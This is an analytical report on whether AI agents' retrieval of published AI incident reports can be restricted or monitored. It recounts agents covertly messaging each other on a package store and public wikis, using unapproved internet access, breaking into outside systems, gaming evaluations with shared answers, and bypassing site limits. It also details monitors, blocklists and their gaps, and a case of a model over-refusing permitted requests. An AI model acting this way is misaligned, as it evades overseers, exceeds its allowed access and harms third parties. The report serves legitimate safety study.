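The researchers don't know whether the tasks were part of training or an evaluation. If they were training tasks, the notes could also have influenced the model's weights, as may have happened with OpenAI's package store. The researchers could read the agents' posts but not their reasoning, so they can say little about motives. The number of names may not match the number of agents, since one agent could have used several.

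The researchers attribute the posts to internal OpenAI agents because of names such as "OpenAIResearcher" and evidence from network records. OpenAI initially said it could not respond to findings it had not been able to review, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*, which relays Reuters reporting. The company denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation and said the activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face break-in. The researchers also believe the two groups of agents were distinct. Centrum.cz reports that OpenAI later acknowledged what it called the "wiki incident" and conceded that it would have to change how it reports such behaviour.

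| | OpenAI's package store | DSE wiki |
|---|---|---|
| First use | First request for help on 12 May | First links posted on 24 May |
| Busiest known period | 8–13 July | 16–22 June |
| Participants | About 1,200 agents on the main July board | More than 3,700 self-given names |
| Volume | More than 70,000 messages and files on the main July board | About 18,000 posts, including those on other sites |
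| Speed | 53 agents posting within three hours | 14 minutes from a posted method to a claim of success |
| What persisted | The first board's messages did not carry over to the new store, but later agents used some of the July material | Backup pages, and most deleted text in the edit history |

### How sanctioned shared boards differ

Developers choose which sessions can use an approved store, such as those in Anthropic's Managed Agents. OpenAI trains its models to use an official collaboration tool that lets an agent start a few helpers, divide a task among them and exchange information with them.

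No operator had decided which agents should work together on the improvised boards, or for what purpose. Agents with separate assignments pooled their work, even though at least some of the tests were meant to measure what each could do alone. If an agent took an answer from the wiki, its score could be a poor measure of its research ability.

Nobody had decided whose instructions an agent should follow. Wijk and colleagues think agents may have treated requests on the July board as instructions. One OpenAI researcher pointed out that the company had trained its agents to collaborate in certain settings, which could explain their willingness to cooperate. Some agents gave up their own chance of completing a task to run a test for the group. One announced a risky plan and waited about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead.

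Agents on the July board couldn't be sure who had written a message, because any of them could post under any name. On 13 July one agent accidentally impersonated another and set off an action it hadn't intended. Agents then started adding cryptographic signatures, which let a reader check that two messages came from the same author. By the end of the day at least 19 agents had published the keys needed to check their signatures, and had sent 429 signed messages. But at least one agent appears to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

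A sanctioned tool can automatically identify who wrote each message, but the message can still be false. If the founder had shared its notes through one, the newcomer would still have received the mistaken belief about the scoring.

### Working notes and incident reports

The records in both cases were mainly working notes that agents wrote for other agents during their tasks, whereas people usually write incident reports afterwards for other people.

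A working note is much easier to act on than a published report. Its readers often had the same task as its author and worked in the same kind of environment, and the note might be only minutes old. It could contain an exact answer or a program ready to run. A published report seldom fits its reader's situation so closely. How quickly agents used one another's notes in 2026 is therefore a poor guide to how much they would gain from published reports.

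The agents also came across many of the notes in places they were already using, so the two cases provide little evidence about how often an agent would search for an incident report on its own.

None of these accounts describes an agent that retrieved a published report of an earlier AI failure and used it to avoid or repeat that failure. But the investigators weren't looking for this. Wijk and colleagues searched the full set of transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, which did not include reading incident reports. The first public reports about the Hugging Face break-in also appeared after the period they studied, so the agents on the July board could not have read them.

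The agents did act on other published documents. They got their mistaken belief about the scoring from the ExploitGym paper, and on 19 July agents found and used a public record of a recently discovered software flaw, according to OpenAI. Neither document described an AI failure, but both cases show that agents will apply what they read to their own situation.

Some of the working notes have since become public records. collusion.wiki offers the agents' posts for download, with personal information removed, and Wijk and colleagues quote messages from the July board. A later agent with a search tool could now find notes that earlier agents wrote only for the agents working beside them.

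## Whether retrieval can be restricted

Nobody can reliably keep a published incident report from every agent that can search the web. The most effective measures either act before publication or cut the agent off from the live web, and both have serious drawbacks. Blocking particular sites and asking crawlers to stay away are easier but leave large gaps, which several research groups measured in 2025 and 2026. The table lists the measures in order, from those a report's author can take to those applied to the agent that might read it.

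| Measure | Who has to act | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding detail | The report's author | Accounts by journalists, outside researchers and affected organisations |
| Confidential reporting | The developer and a regulator | The same accounts, and leaks |
| Access tiers | The site that hosts the report | Copies that permitted readers post elsewhere |
| robots.txt | The operator of each crawler or fetch tool | Any tool that ignores the file |
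| Blocklist | The operator of the search tool | Copies at other addresses |
| Frozen or curated web | The agent's operator | Reports already in the collection |
| Separate memories | The agents' operator | Notes in any other place the agents share |
| Deleting notes | The store's operator | Backups, logs and copies |

### Withholding detail and limiting who can read it

Unpublished text cannot appear in search results, so withholding detail works even against agents whose operators would ignore a request or a blocklist. Withholding also keeps the detail from other developers and from researchers who might have found a mistake in the company's account.

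An author can reduce that drawback by saying what is missing, so that readers can at least ask about it. Wijk and colleagues state at the start of their analysis of the Hugging Face break-in that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

A developer controls only its own account of a failure, and others can publish theirs without its permission. Epoch AI published what agents had attempted on its website, and collusion.wiki reconstructed the DSE wiki case from public posts.

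With access tiers, everyone can read a summary but only approved readers can open the full report. Hugging Face offers a lighter version of this for datasets. The Hugging Face page *Search-time Data Contamination* hosts the logs of an experiment by the company Scale AI, and visitors must log in, share their contact details and accept conditions before they can open the files. An agent with no account could not read them through an ordinary web request.

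That experiment, reported in *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025), also showed how such a gate fails. AI agents found the answers to test questions online. The official copies of two of the tests were gated on Hugging Face, but people with access had uploaded open copies, and the agents found those. One person with access is enough to defeat a gate, even if they mean no harm.

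### What the law keeps from the public

Some incident reports go to a government and may never reach the open web. Under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must report a serious incident to a national authority. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider normally has up to 15 days to report after learning of the incident, but only 10 for a death and 2 for a disruption of critical infrastructure.

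This duty depends on the high-risk rules, which do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Since August 2025, Article 55 has separately required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Article 78 requires the authorities to protect the confidential information they receive, but it does not stop a company from publishing its own account.

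California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law exempts these reports from public-records requests, but from 2027 the office must publish an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated information from them. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to report a safety incident to the state within 72 hours.

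These laws will keep only a small part of the record from agents. The pharmacy agent's overspending would probably not meet any of the definitions, and neither would most entries in the public databases. In the cases the laws do cover, they mainly disadvantage other developers, who cannot learn from an annual total which safeguard failed. The regulator would have to tell them separately.

### Requests to crawlers

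A website can ask automated visitors to stay away by publishing a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages each named visitor may read. Visitors can ignore the file. The request also has to cover both the crawlers that build a search index and the fetchers that open a page to answer a user's question. If a company's crawler obeys but its fetcher does not, a failure report on the site stays out of the company's index, but an agent that has the address can still open it.

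*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) tested the file's effect on a busy university website. The researchers posted three versions for two weeks each. The first called for a 30-second wait between pages, the second limited most bots to one section of the site, and the third banned most bots entirely. The percentages show how much of each bot's behaviour complied.

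| Visitor | Wait 30 seconds | One section only | No pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI's fetcher) | 91.0% | 13.1% | 100% |
| GPTBot (OpenAI's training crawler) | 63.4% | 30.5% | 100% |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic's crawler) | 48.0% | 100% | 100% |
| PerplexityBot (Perplexity's search crawler) | 93.3% | 90.0% | 20.2% |
| Average for all visitors | 61.8% | 31.4% | 26.1% |

Average compliance fell as the requests became stricter, although a complete ban worked on three of these four. The researchers identified visitors by the names they gave, which other software can fake. Some visitors complied without opening the file, so part of the apparent compliance was probably due to chance.

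The results for OpenAI's fetcher are out of date. OpenAI later removed wording that applied robots.txt to ChatGPT-User, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*. OpenAI now states in its documentation that "robots.txt rules may not apply" because a user initiates the visit, and it directs site owners who want to stay out of search results to a different visitor name, OAI-SearchBot. Search Engine Journal reports that Perplexity takes a similar view of its own fetcher, while Anthropic states that all three of its bots respect robots.txt.

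Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, checked such statements by logging every visit to two websites they controlled while they asked AI services about the sites' pages. Anthropic's fetcher had requested robots.txt within the hour before 99.9% of its page requests. OpenAI's never requested it, and the researchers saw no request they could attribute to xAI's. The sites' robots.txt allowed everything, so the experiment did not test whether Anthropic's fetcher would obey a ban.

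Larger surveys of real websites come mostly from TollBit, which sells content licensing and benefits from evidence that AI companies take pages without permission. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) found that 13.26% of AI bots' requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 3.3%. PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026) reports that about 15% of the page-fetching agents TollBit identified in Europe reached disallowed URLs in the first half of 2026. The 13.26% figure counts requests and the 15% figure counts agents, so comparing them does not show a trend.

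An agent that obeyed robots.txt perfectly would still miss most bans on automated copying. *ScrapeBench* (Imperial, Slate and Kolt, 2026) examined 1,895 popular websites and found that 1,626 forbid automated copying, 1,024 of them (63%) only in their terms of service. The researchers gave six AI models a fetch tool and asked them to copy each site's landing page. Grok refrained on 11% of the sites that forbid copying, and the other five models almost never did. Models that looked up a site's rules first still broke them.

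The operator's instructions made a large difference. When the prompt contained the site's rules and a strong legal warning, Claude declined to copy 85.9% of the forbidden sites, Gemini 85.7%, and Qwen only 13.8%. Telling the models to ignore the rules made most of them copy nearly everything, but Claude refused almost every request, including 98.5% of those for sites that did not forbid copying. An operator could therefore persuade some agents to respect a request to stay away from a report, but they might also refuse pages they are free to read.

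A site can also block automated fetchers instead of asking them to stay away. Imperial and colleagues found that about 30% of the sites they examined blocked their automated collection, so they had to open those sites' terms of service in a browser. Blocking works less well against a fetcher that resembles an ordinary reader. Chen and colleagues found that xAI's requests carried a normal web browser's identification and came from more than a thousand networks.

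Their tests also showed that the fetchers of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI did not read text that a page displays only by running JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. A report published that way would be readable in a browser but invisible to these three tools. This barrier is accidental and would disappear if the companies changed their software. It would not stop an agent that operates a real browser, and it would also hide the report from an agent looking for safety advice.

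### Blocklists and the copies they miss

A blocklist works inside the search tool, so it does not depend on the agent following instructions. The best evidence on blocklists comes from Han and colleagues, who tested three of Perplexity's search agents on well-known benchmarks. For about 3% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult academic questions, the agents retrieved a copy of the test from Hugging Face that included the answers. When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%.

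The blocklist removed some of the advantage from leaked answers. Over the whole test, though, the drop was small compared with the effect of turning search off, and the researchers concluded that much of the useful evidence, possibly including leaked answers, was on other sites. They recommend several layers of filtering instead of a single list of addresses.

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later study, used medical tests whose questions circulate beyond Hugging Face, on exam-preparation sites, question banks and forums. On MedMCQA, an older test, the agent retrieved the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. For 60 of 100 questions sampled from another test, Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer. A blocklist of only the original host would have missed many of these pages.

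Blocklists also become outdated. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) examined blocklists for training data and found that blocking a few sites helped considerably at first, because most copies were there, but the listed links soon expired and the content spread elsewhere.

News coverage spreads an incident report in the same way. Fortune summarised OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in and the independent analysis on the day they came out. Both METR and Redwood Research host the analysis, so blocking one site leaves the other copy available. Blocking particular phrases would not catch translations. Centrum.cz covered the DSE wiki case in Czech, and its article shares almost no wording with the English originals. Summaries are even harder to catch, because a two-line summary may contain the one fact an agent needs and none of the original sentences.

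As an invented example, suppose a report exists in 20 versions and a blocklist has a 90% chance of catching each one, independently of the others. The chance that it catches all 20 is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If it has a 99% chance of catching each version, the chance of catching all 20 rises to about 82%. Real misses probably cluster, since someone who compiles a list in English may overlook every translation. Clustering makes a complete block more likely than calculated here, but it also means that more versions remain available when the block fails.

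With an incomplete blocklist, the agent can still find one of the remaining versions, but these may be less detailed or rank too low to appear in the results, so the list reduces P(find given search) without bringing it to zero. However, a blocklist usually removes a whole site. An operator who blocked the AI Incident Database to keep agents from learning about failures would also prevent the hospital's agent from learning how to avoid them.

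### Why a canary string does not stop a search

A canary string is a unique sequence of characters that an author places in a document. Before training, a developer's software scans the collected text for known strings and discards the documents that contain them. The string keeps a document out of the training data only if somebody runs that scan.

The scan normally does not happen at inference time. The search tool fetches the page and copies its text, including the canary string, into the context, where the agent can read it. A canary string can therefore keep a report out of a model's training data without preventing the same model from retrieving it through search.

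A developer could build a search tool that drops any page containing a canary string. This would be simple to program, but the tool would miss any version of a report that lacks the string. Han and colleagues found copies of two tests from which third parties had removed the string, and a journalist who summarises a report has no reason to include it. Agreed canary strings would mainly help authors and developers who already want to cooperate, and authors would have to decide for each report whether cautious agents should lose access too.

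### A frozen or curated copy of the web

An operator can give an agent a list of what it may read instead of blocking specific material. A frozen web is a copy of the web saved on a certain date, so it contains nothing published later. A curated web contains only approved sources. The hospital could limit its purchasing agent to suppliers' catalogues, the hospital's own rules and a short collection of safety advice.

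Han and colleagues used a search filter to exclude pages dated after each test's release. Accuracy fell on two of the three tests but stayed well above the level without search, so the agents could still do much of their research. The filter relied on each page's recorded date, so undated pages could get through. A stored copy of web pages avoids this weakness if its compilers recorded when they collected each page.

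Freezing the material an agent can search works well for evaluations, which seldom need recent information, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues recommend isolated test environments for this reason. It suits everyday work less well, because an agent ordering gloves from a six-month-old copy of the web would have the wrong prices and miss recent recalls. Someone also has to maintain a curated collection. Freezing also depends on the agent having no other access to the live internet. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents obtained internet access that the company had not approved.

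### Separate memories and deleted notes

Separating agents' memories limits how far a retrieved record can spread. In the invented calculation for 1,000 runs, giving each agent its own notes would bring the expected number of uses back down from about 270 to 3. But the operator would lose the benefits of sharing, including warnings about harmful mistakes. Less drastically, the operator can let agents read a common store but not write to it, so that a person decides which lessons go in.

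Codex has an option that prevents sessions that used web search from being stored in memory. Neither setting covers places that people don't usually think of as memory, such as OpenAI's package store.

Deleting a note does not remove copies in logs or backups, or reverse any effect the note had during training. OpenAI's agents also started a new message board after the company removed the old one.

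Withdrawing or correcting a published report also takes time to have an effect, because AI services keep copies of the pages they fetch. When Chen and colleagues changed a test page, OpenAI's service began to give updated answers after about 30 minutes, while Anthropic's and xAI's kept giving outdated ones for a day or more. All three used a page fetched for one customer to answer another. On about 90 popular homepages, 7% of Anthropic's answers came from a copy more than a week old.

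Websites can attach an instruction not to store a page. OpenAI and xAI ignored it. In mid-October 2026, Anthropic's service started fetching new copies of such pages on the researchers' sites, but not consistently on a public site. An author who removes dangerous detail from a report can therefore expect agents to receive the old version for at least a day.

### The case for open publication and the case for restriction

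The strongest argument for openness is that nobody knows in advance who will need a report. A hospital that has never heard of the pharmacy and belongs to no private network of developers could make the same mistake. Public reports reach that hospital, its software supplier and any agent that checks for known problems before it acts. They also let outsiders test a company's account. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company kept the public informed during its investigation because sharing lessons with the wider community is valuable.

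Supporters of openness can also point out that restriction is uneven because only careful operators install the blocklist, so the agents left with full access may be the ones with the weakest supervision. Within one company, a blocklist applies to cautious agents as well as those acting against their instructions, but only the latter have a reason to look for a way around it.

The case for restriction is that a company cannot recall a published report, even after it fixes the weakness the report describes. A passage that is harmless now could help a more capable system years later, especially if it describes monitoring that the company still uses. Developers who need the full technical account could receive it privately, so the public would lose little if the open version left it out.

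Imperfect restriction can still be worthwhile. If it halves the chance that a search finds a usable record, it halves P(use), as long as the other two steps stay the same. That matters if a single successful attempt could be catastrophic, as Yudkowsky fears. The reduction would be smaller if an agent kept searching after finding nothing.

The disagreement depends largely on whether private channels would reach the people who have to make repairs. If so, publishing operational detail openly adds risk and little protection. Otherwise, secrecy leaves weaknesses in place that agents can discover independently, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Nobody has measured how well private channels work for AI incidents. Companies have been slow to learn from one another even with public reports, so relying on private sharing alone would be risky. The case for secrecy is much stronger for a working method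 of bypassing a safeguard than for the fact that the safeguard failed.

### Filtering training data when the agent can search

Some researchers propose filtering the training data instead. Kyle O'Brien, Spencer Kitts, Cameron Tice and Alek Westover trained models from scratch with and without text relevant to subversion, such as strategies for getting around developers' controls and information about defences against those strategies. The filtered models knew much less about subversion but kept their general knowledge of machine learning. The argument for filtering is that a model with harmful aims would be less able to act on them if it did not know how its developers try to catch it.

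Search weakens this case, because an agent can look up what the filter removed. In their earlier experiment on biology, O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on filtered data could use the missing knowledge once it was in their context. For an agent with unrestricted web access, filtering mainly means that it has to search for the information. This still has some value, because the agent knows little about the subject it has to search for, and the operator can record the search.

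A second argument for filtering, made by Tice and colleagues, is that models may pick up behavioural tendencies from descriptions of AI in their training text. Search weakens this argument less, because retrieving a report does not change a model's weights.

Filtering makes the most sense for an agent that also has no search tool, or only a curated one, because the agent then can't get the material through search either. Filtering has drawbacks in every setting, because a model that knows little about how AI systems fail is less helpful to engineers trying to prevent failures and may not recognise that a task resembles a known accident.

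### Publishing causes and remedies without a working method

Software companies faced a similar dispute over security flaws, and many settled on coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and allows time for a repair. The maker then publishes a notice listing the affected versions and the steps users can take to protect themselves. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, normally gives makers 90 days. If the maker releases a repair in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that users can install the repair. Without a deadline, a maker could keep a flaw secret indefinitely and would have less reason to fix it.

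An AI developer could publish an incident in similar stages. The pharmacy might announce in the first week that its agent had exceeded a spending limit for nine days, that no automatic alert existed and that large orders now need a person's approval. The hospital could act on that at once. Other developers and investigators would receive the logs, the exact instructions and the details of the pharmacy's remaining checks. The public could read more of this material once the pharmacy had replaced those checks.

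OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in disclosed much more than this first stage would. Under a staged approach, OpenAI could have published the same dates, causes, missed warnings and repairs, and shared the working details only with the affected companies and outside investigators. It could also have stated what it had left out, as Wijk and colleagues did in their analysis, so that readers could judge whether the omissions mattered.

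The precedent fits AI incidents imperfectly. A software flaw usually has one maker and a repair that users can install. If an agent misreads its instructions, the cause may lie in the model, the customer's prompt or the tools, and three companies may each expect another to fix it. Some weaknesses have no complete repair, so a fixed deadline could make them public while people can still exploit them. Without a deadline, a company that withholds details until it has fixed the problem could end up keeping them secret permanently.

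Causes and remedies can also help an agent attempting something forbidden. From a notice that large orders now need approval, an agent can infer that small ones may not. No rule can cleanly separate helpful details from harmful ones, so an editor has to decide how much another company needs to know to make the repair. For example, the pharmacy could disclose that it added an approval step but withhold the amount that triggers it.

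## Whether retrieval can be monitored

No practical measure can block every agent's access to every incident report, so developers and operators may want to know when an agent reads one. They can often find out, because an agent that searches, opens pages and saves notes leaves a record at each step, unlike a model that uses something it learned in training. But in 2026, companies that had records of their agents' actions often took weeks or months to understand or act on them.

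### What a retrieval leaves behind

Suppose the hospital's agent queries a search tool for failures of purchasing systems, opens the pharmacy's account of one at a particular address, and saves a note. It may also write out its reasoning, or chain of thought, for instance that a spending alert would be a sensible precaution. If the fetch tool visits the pharmacy's site live, the site's server usually logs the time, the page, the visitor's network address and the name the visiting software gives.

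The table shows who could keep each record if the hospital uses a commercial model on the developer's servers.

| Record | Developer | Operator (the hospital) | Owner of the visited site | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search queries and results | Yes | If it logs tool use | No | No |
| Addresses of fetched pages | Yes | If it logs tool use | Only visits to its own pages | No |
| Memory reads and writes | Yes | If it logs them or hosts the store | No | Only if the store is public |
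| Chain of thought | Yes | Depends on what the developer passes on | No | No |
| The site's server log | No | No | Yes | Only if the site publishes it |

The developer is in the best position to monitor retrieval because its servers process everything in the model's context, although its privacy terms may limit what it keeps.

Search logs and site logs do not always show which agents have read a report of an AI failure. A search log lists the results the tool returned, but a model that filters those results may never have read a report listed there. A site's log can miss readers because AI services reuse the pages they fetch, so one logged visit could represent several agents.

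### Tracing a later act to a note

Memory is easier to audit if software automatically records which session wrote each note and when, which pages that session had opened, and which later sessions read the note. Software should keep this record because a model may misstate where it learned something.

Suppose that in September the hospital's agent refuses to order 40,000 pairs of gloves without a person's approval, and nobody remembers giving it that rule. An auditor sees in the log that the agent had read a file called "ordering limits". The auditor can follow the file's record to a session in May, and that session's log to the pharmacy's account. Without a record of the source, the auditor could read the rule but not find out where it came from. If the rule doesn't suit the hospital, the operator can delete it and find every other session in which it was read.

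The trail doesn't prove that the note caused the refusal, since the agent might have asked for approval anyway. Anthropic used a method that could help settle this when it investigated four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. Its researchers restarted a model partway through a recorded session, changed the evidence in its context and checked whether it acted differently. When they added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with it much less often.

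The auditor could similarly rerun the glove order with and without the note. If the agent asked for approval in 45 of 50 runs with the note and 5 of 50 without it, the note almost certainly caused the increase. This works only if the hospital has kept the full context and can still use the same version of the model.

OpenAI's package store had no such system, and the agents' shared login didn't show who had written a message. Wijk and colleagues could still trace most of the messages they sampled, because OpenAI had kept the agents' transcripts. Investigators can therefore use transcripts to trace sources afterwards, but this is too slow to stop an agent that is already using a note.

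### Records that people did not understand in time

Monitoring prevents harm only if somebody keeps the record, recognises what it means and acts on it. Developers in the 2026 cases had usually kept the records but often did not recognise what was in them.

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed its own hacking tests. To publish quickly, it relied on an AI agent to search roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reported three break-ins. The search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access, and Anthropic found them in August while gathering material for METR. They contained a fourth break-in, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

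Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those, found the four known incidents again and found no others as severe. This is reassuring, but four cases are a small test, because a scan that caught each such incident 70% of the time would still find all four about 24% of the time. Anthropic also knew about the four when it designed the scan.

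Site owners can also miss intrusions. None of the organisations affected by the first three incidents had detected the intrusion before Anthropic told them, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face, by contrast, announced on 16 July that somebody had broken in, three days before the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether OpenAI's data was affected.

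OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection on 20 July by comparing records. OpenAI had found Hugging Face logins among files its agents had stored, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of those logins. Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

### The 27 June alert

Two weeks before the break-in, OpenAI's staff recognised part of what was happening. On 27 June a security tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to agents in a hacking test that were using the package store as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. About a month earlier, another internal team had seen an agent using the board and other agents reaching the internet without permission.

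When OpenAI replaced the store in early July, it removed the shared login from new research work and blocked the weaknesses it had found. These steps dealt with the software, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the board or understand why it mattered.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. Its account doesn't explain why the on-call staff gave the advice they did. The staff may have thought the alert was routine, since a hacking test normally produces alarming network activity.

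The staff already had the important fact, so more logging would not have fixed this. OpenAI now plans written rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, including unauthorised communication between agents, and who can decide to pause a test. In October, Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations after finding that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around websites' restrictions, according to Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

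### What outsiders can find

Outsiders uncovered the DSE wiki case without access to OpenAI's systems. Willison (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that the wiki's human moderator had noticed unwanted edits by 2 June and removed them as spam. The four researchers who later investigated had the wiki's edit history and visitor records. About 98.5% of the agents' edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which OpenAI uses. Within minutes of an edit, an address that OpenAI lists as belonging to its fetch tool usually visited the same page.

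Willison, a software developer, turned the researchers' data into a database that anyone can search. He pointed out that nobody had explained how the agents found this wiki. The agents' search queries might show how, but only OpenAI could have those.

Reuters, drawing on the work of six independent investigators, later reported that OpenAI's agents had used ten more websites to communicate, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. The sites included a high-school teacher's chemistry pages and the personal sites of Polish technology workers. Their owners probably don't check their logs for AI agents.

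Transluce, a nonprofit research group, regularly publishes such discoveries. Its *Incident Investigations* lists five from 23 September to 14 October 2026, three of them on its volunteer blog. For two of the five, the investigators could not identify the model or its operator, so they had nobody to ask for the missing logs.

Outside investigators mostly find agents that write something in a public place or send requests through a public service. An agent that only reads an incident report, such as a pharmacy's account of an AI failure, leaves at most a line in the pharmacy's private log. Outside investigators are therefore much better at finding shared notes than at finding agents that read incident reports.

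Monitoring can also show that a company knew more than it had disclosed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, notes that OpenAI addresses visited DSE wiki just before the agents stopped posting, and argues from this that OpenAI knew about the activity before the Hugging Face break-in and chose not to tell anyone. The visits are good evidence that somebody at OpenAI opened the pages, but they don't show what that person concluded or who else heard about it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, OpenAI later said that AI companies have no clear standard for reporting this kind of misaligned behaviour. It promised to publish a framework.

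### Monitoring the chain of thought

A query seldom shows why an agent made it. The query "Purchasing agents that exceeded their budgets" could come from the hospital's cautious agent or from one trying to overspend. The reasoning around the query may show its purpose, so developers have a second model read the agent's chain of thought and actions and flag anything suspicious.

Before July, OpenAI used this kind of monitoring mainly on its internal coding agents. The company has since extended it to training and testing of its most advanced models, and aims to cover every workload where a model has tools. The monitors check for signs of deception, cheating, data theft, sabotage and attempts to bypass safeguards. Reading about another system's failure isn't on that list, so the monitors would respond to what an agent planned or did after reading a report.

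OpenAI wants staff to be notified within 30 minutes of a monitor surfacing a concern. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour. If the teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This rule was not yet in place on 27 June, when the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it.

OpenAI says its current system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI ran this test itself on an incident it had already studied closely, so the system may perform worse on an unfamiliar case. Anthropic ran a similar check on three of its four incidents. Its newest monitors, which block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes Anthropic's chain-of-thought monitors, which review sessions afterwards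 and caught two of the three incidents.

How well chain-of-thought monitoring works also depends on the model. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, the company's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra was less monitorable than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model card calls the decrease "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI's evidence for the decrease comes largely from tests in which researchers told the model to avoid detection. The company also found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Fewer flags could reflect better conduct, less revealing reasoning or both.

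OpenAI monitors every use of Astra with tools in its external deployment, as an additional layer of protection behind the model's own alignment. Logs of queries, page visits and memory operations don't depend on what a model writes in its chain of thought. If the chain of thought becomes less informative, an auditor could still learn from the logs that an agent opened a report, but would find it harder to tell why.

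### Rare events among a million sessions

Harmful retrieval is probably very rare compared with ordinary use, so most alerts from even an accurate monitor may be false. In a hypothetical example, agents run 1,000,000 sessions a day and retrieve incident reports for a harmful purpose in 10 of them. A monitor that catches 90% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would produce 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alerts would be true. If a person needs ten minutes to check each alert, checking them all would take about 168 hours a day, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts.

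The share of alerts that are true is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of sessions that are harmful, s is the share of harmful sessions that the monitor catches, and f is the share of other sessions that it wrongly flags. Catching all 10 harmful sessions would barely help, because there would still be about 1,000 false alerts. For half the alerts to be true, f would have to fall from 0.1% to about nine in a million.

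A second sign can have much the same effect. Suppose a separate monitor looks for actions outside the agent's task, such as the hospital's purchasing agent changing its own spending permissions. It flags 80% of the harmful sessions and 1% of the others. Suppose also that the two monitors' results are independent within each group.

| What triggers an alert | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share that are true | Harmful sessions missed |
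|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious retrieval | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 1 |
| Action outside the task | 8 | 10,000 | 0.08% | 2 |
| Both in one session | 7.2 | 10 | 42% | 2.8 |

Requiring both signs reduces the checking to about three hours a day, but the monitors miss nearly three harmful sessions a day instead of one. The benefit also depends heavily on the two signs occurring independently in harmless sessions. Engineers who test an agent's safeguards may have it read incident reports and then try forbidden actions, so both signs would often appear together in harmless work. If 10% of the wrongly flagged sessions also contained an action outside the task, there would be 100 false alerts, and about 7% of all alerts would be true.

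The second sign appears only once the agent has started to act. An operator could respond to the first sign with more caution, for example by requiring a person to approve the agent's next purchase or change of permissions. That would briefly delay a harmless user, and nobody would have to investigate all 1,009 sessions.

Anthropic's wide search gives some idea of real proportions, although it looked for break-ins rather than harmful reading. Its first scan flagged 1.9% of the transcripts. The four known incidents involved seven test runs, or about one for every 1.3 million flagged transcripts. Anthropic could use a broad first scan because Claude did the second review. In hacking tests, Anthropic doesn't use two of its existing safeguards because they flag too much.

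### Legitimate readers and user privacy

Most people who look up AI failures have good reasons. A safety researcher may open hundreds of reports in a week, and a journalist may search for every known case involving one company. Willison's database lets people ask questions about the wiki agents' notes through an AI agent, so a monitor that flagged every agent reading another agent's notes would flag the agents his readers use.

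An operator could exempt known researchers from alerts, but the hospital wouldn't be among them. The incident databases also ought to attract readers like the hospital's agent. If developers penalised agents in training for opening failure reports, the agents could learn to stop checking for known dangers. Logging such reading without treating it as misconduct would avoid this.

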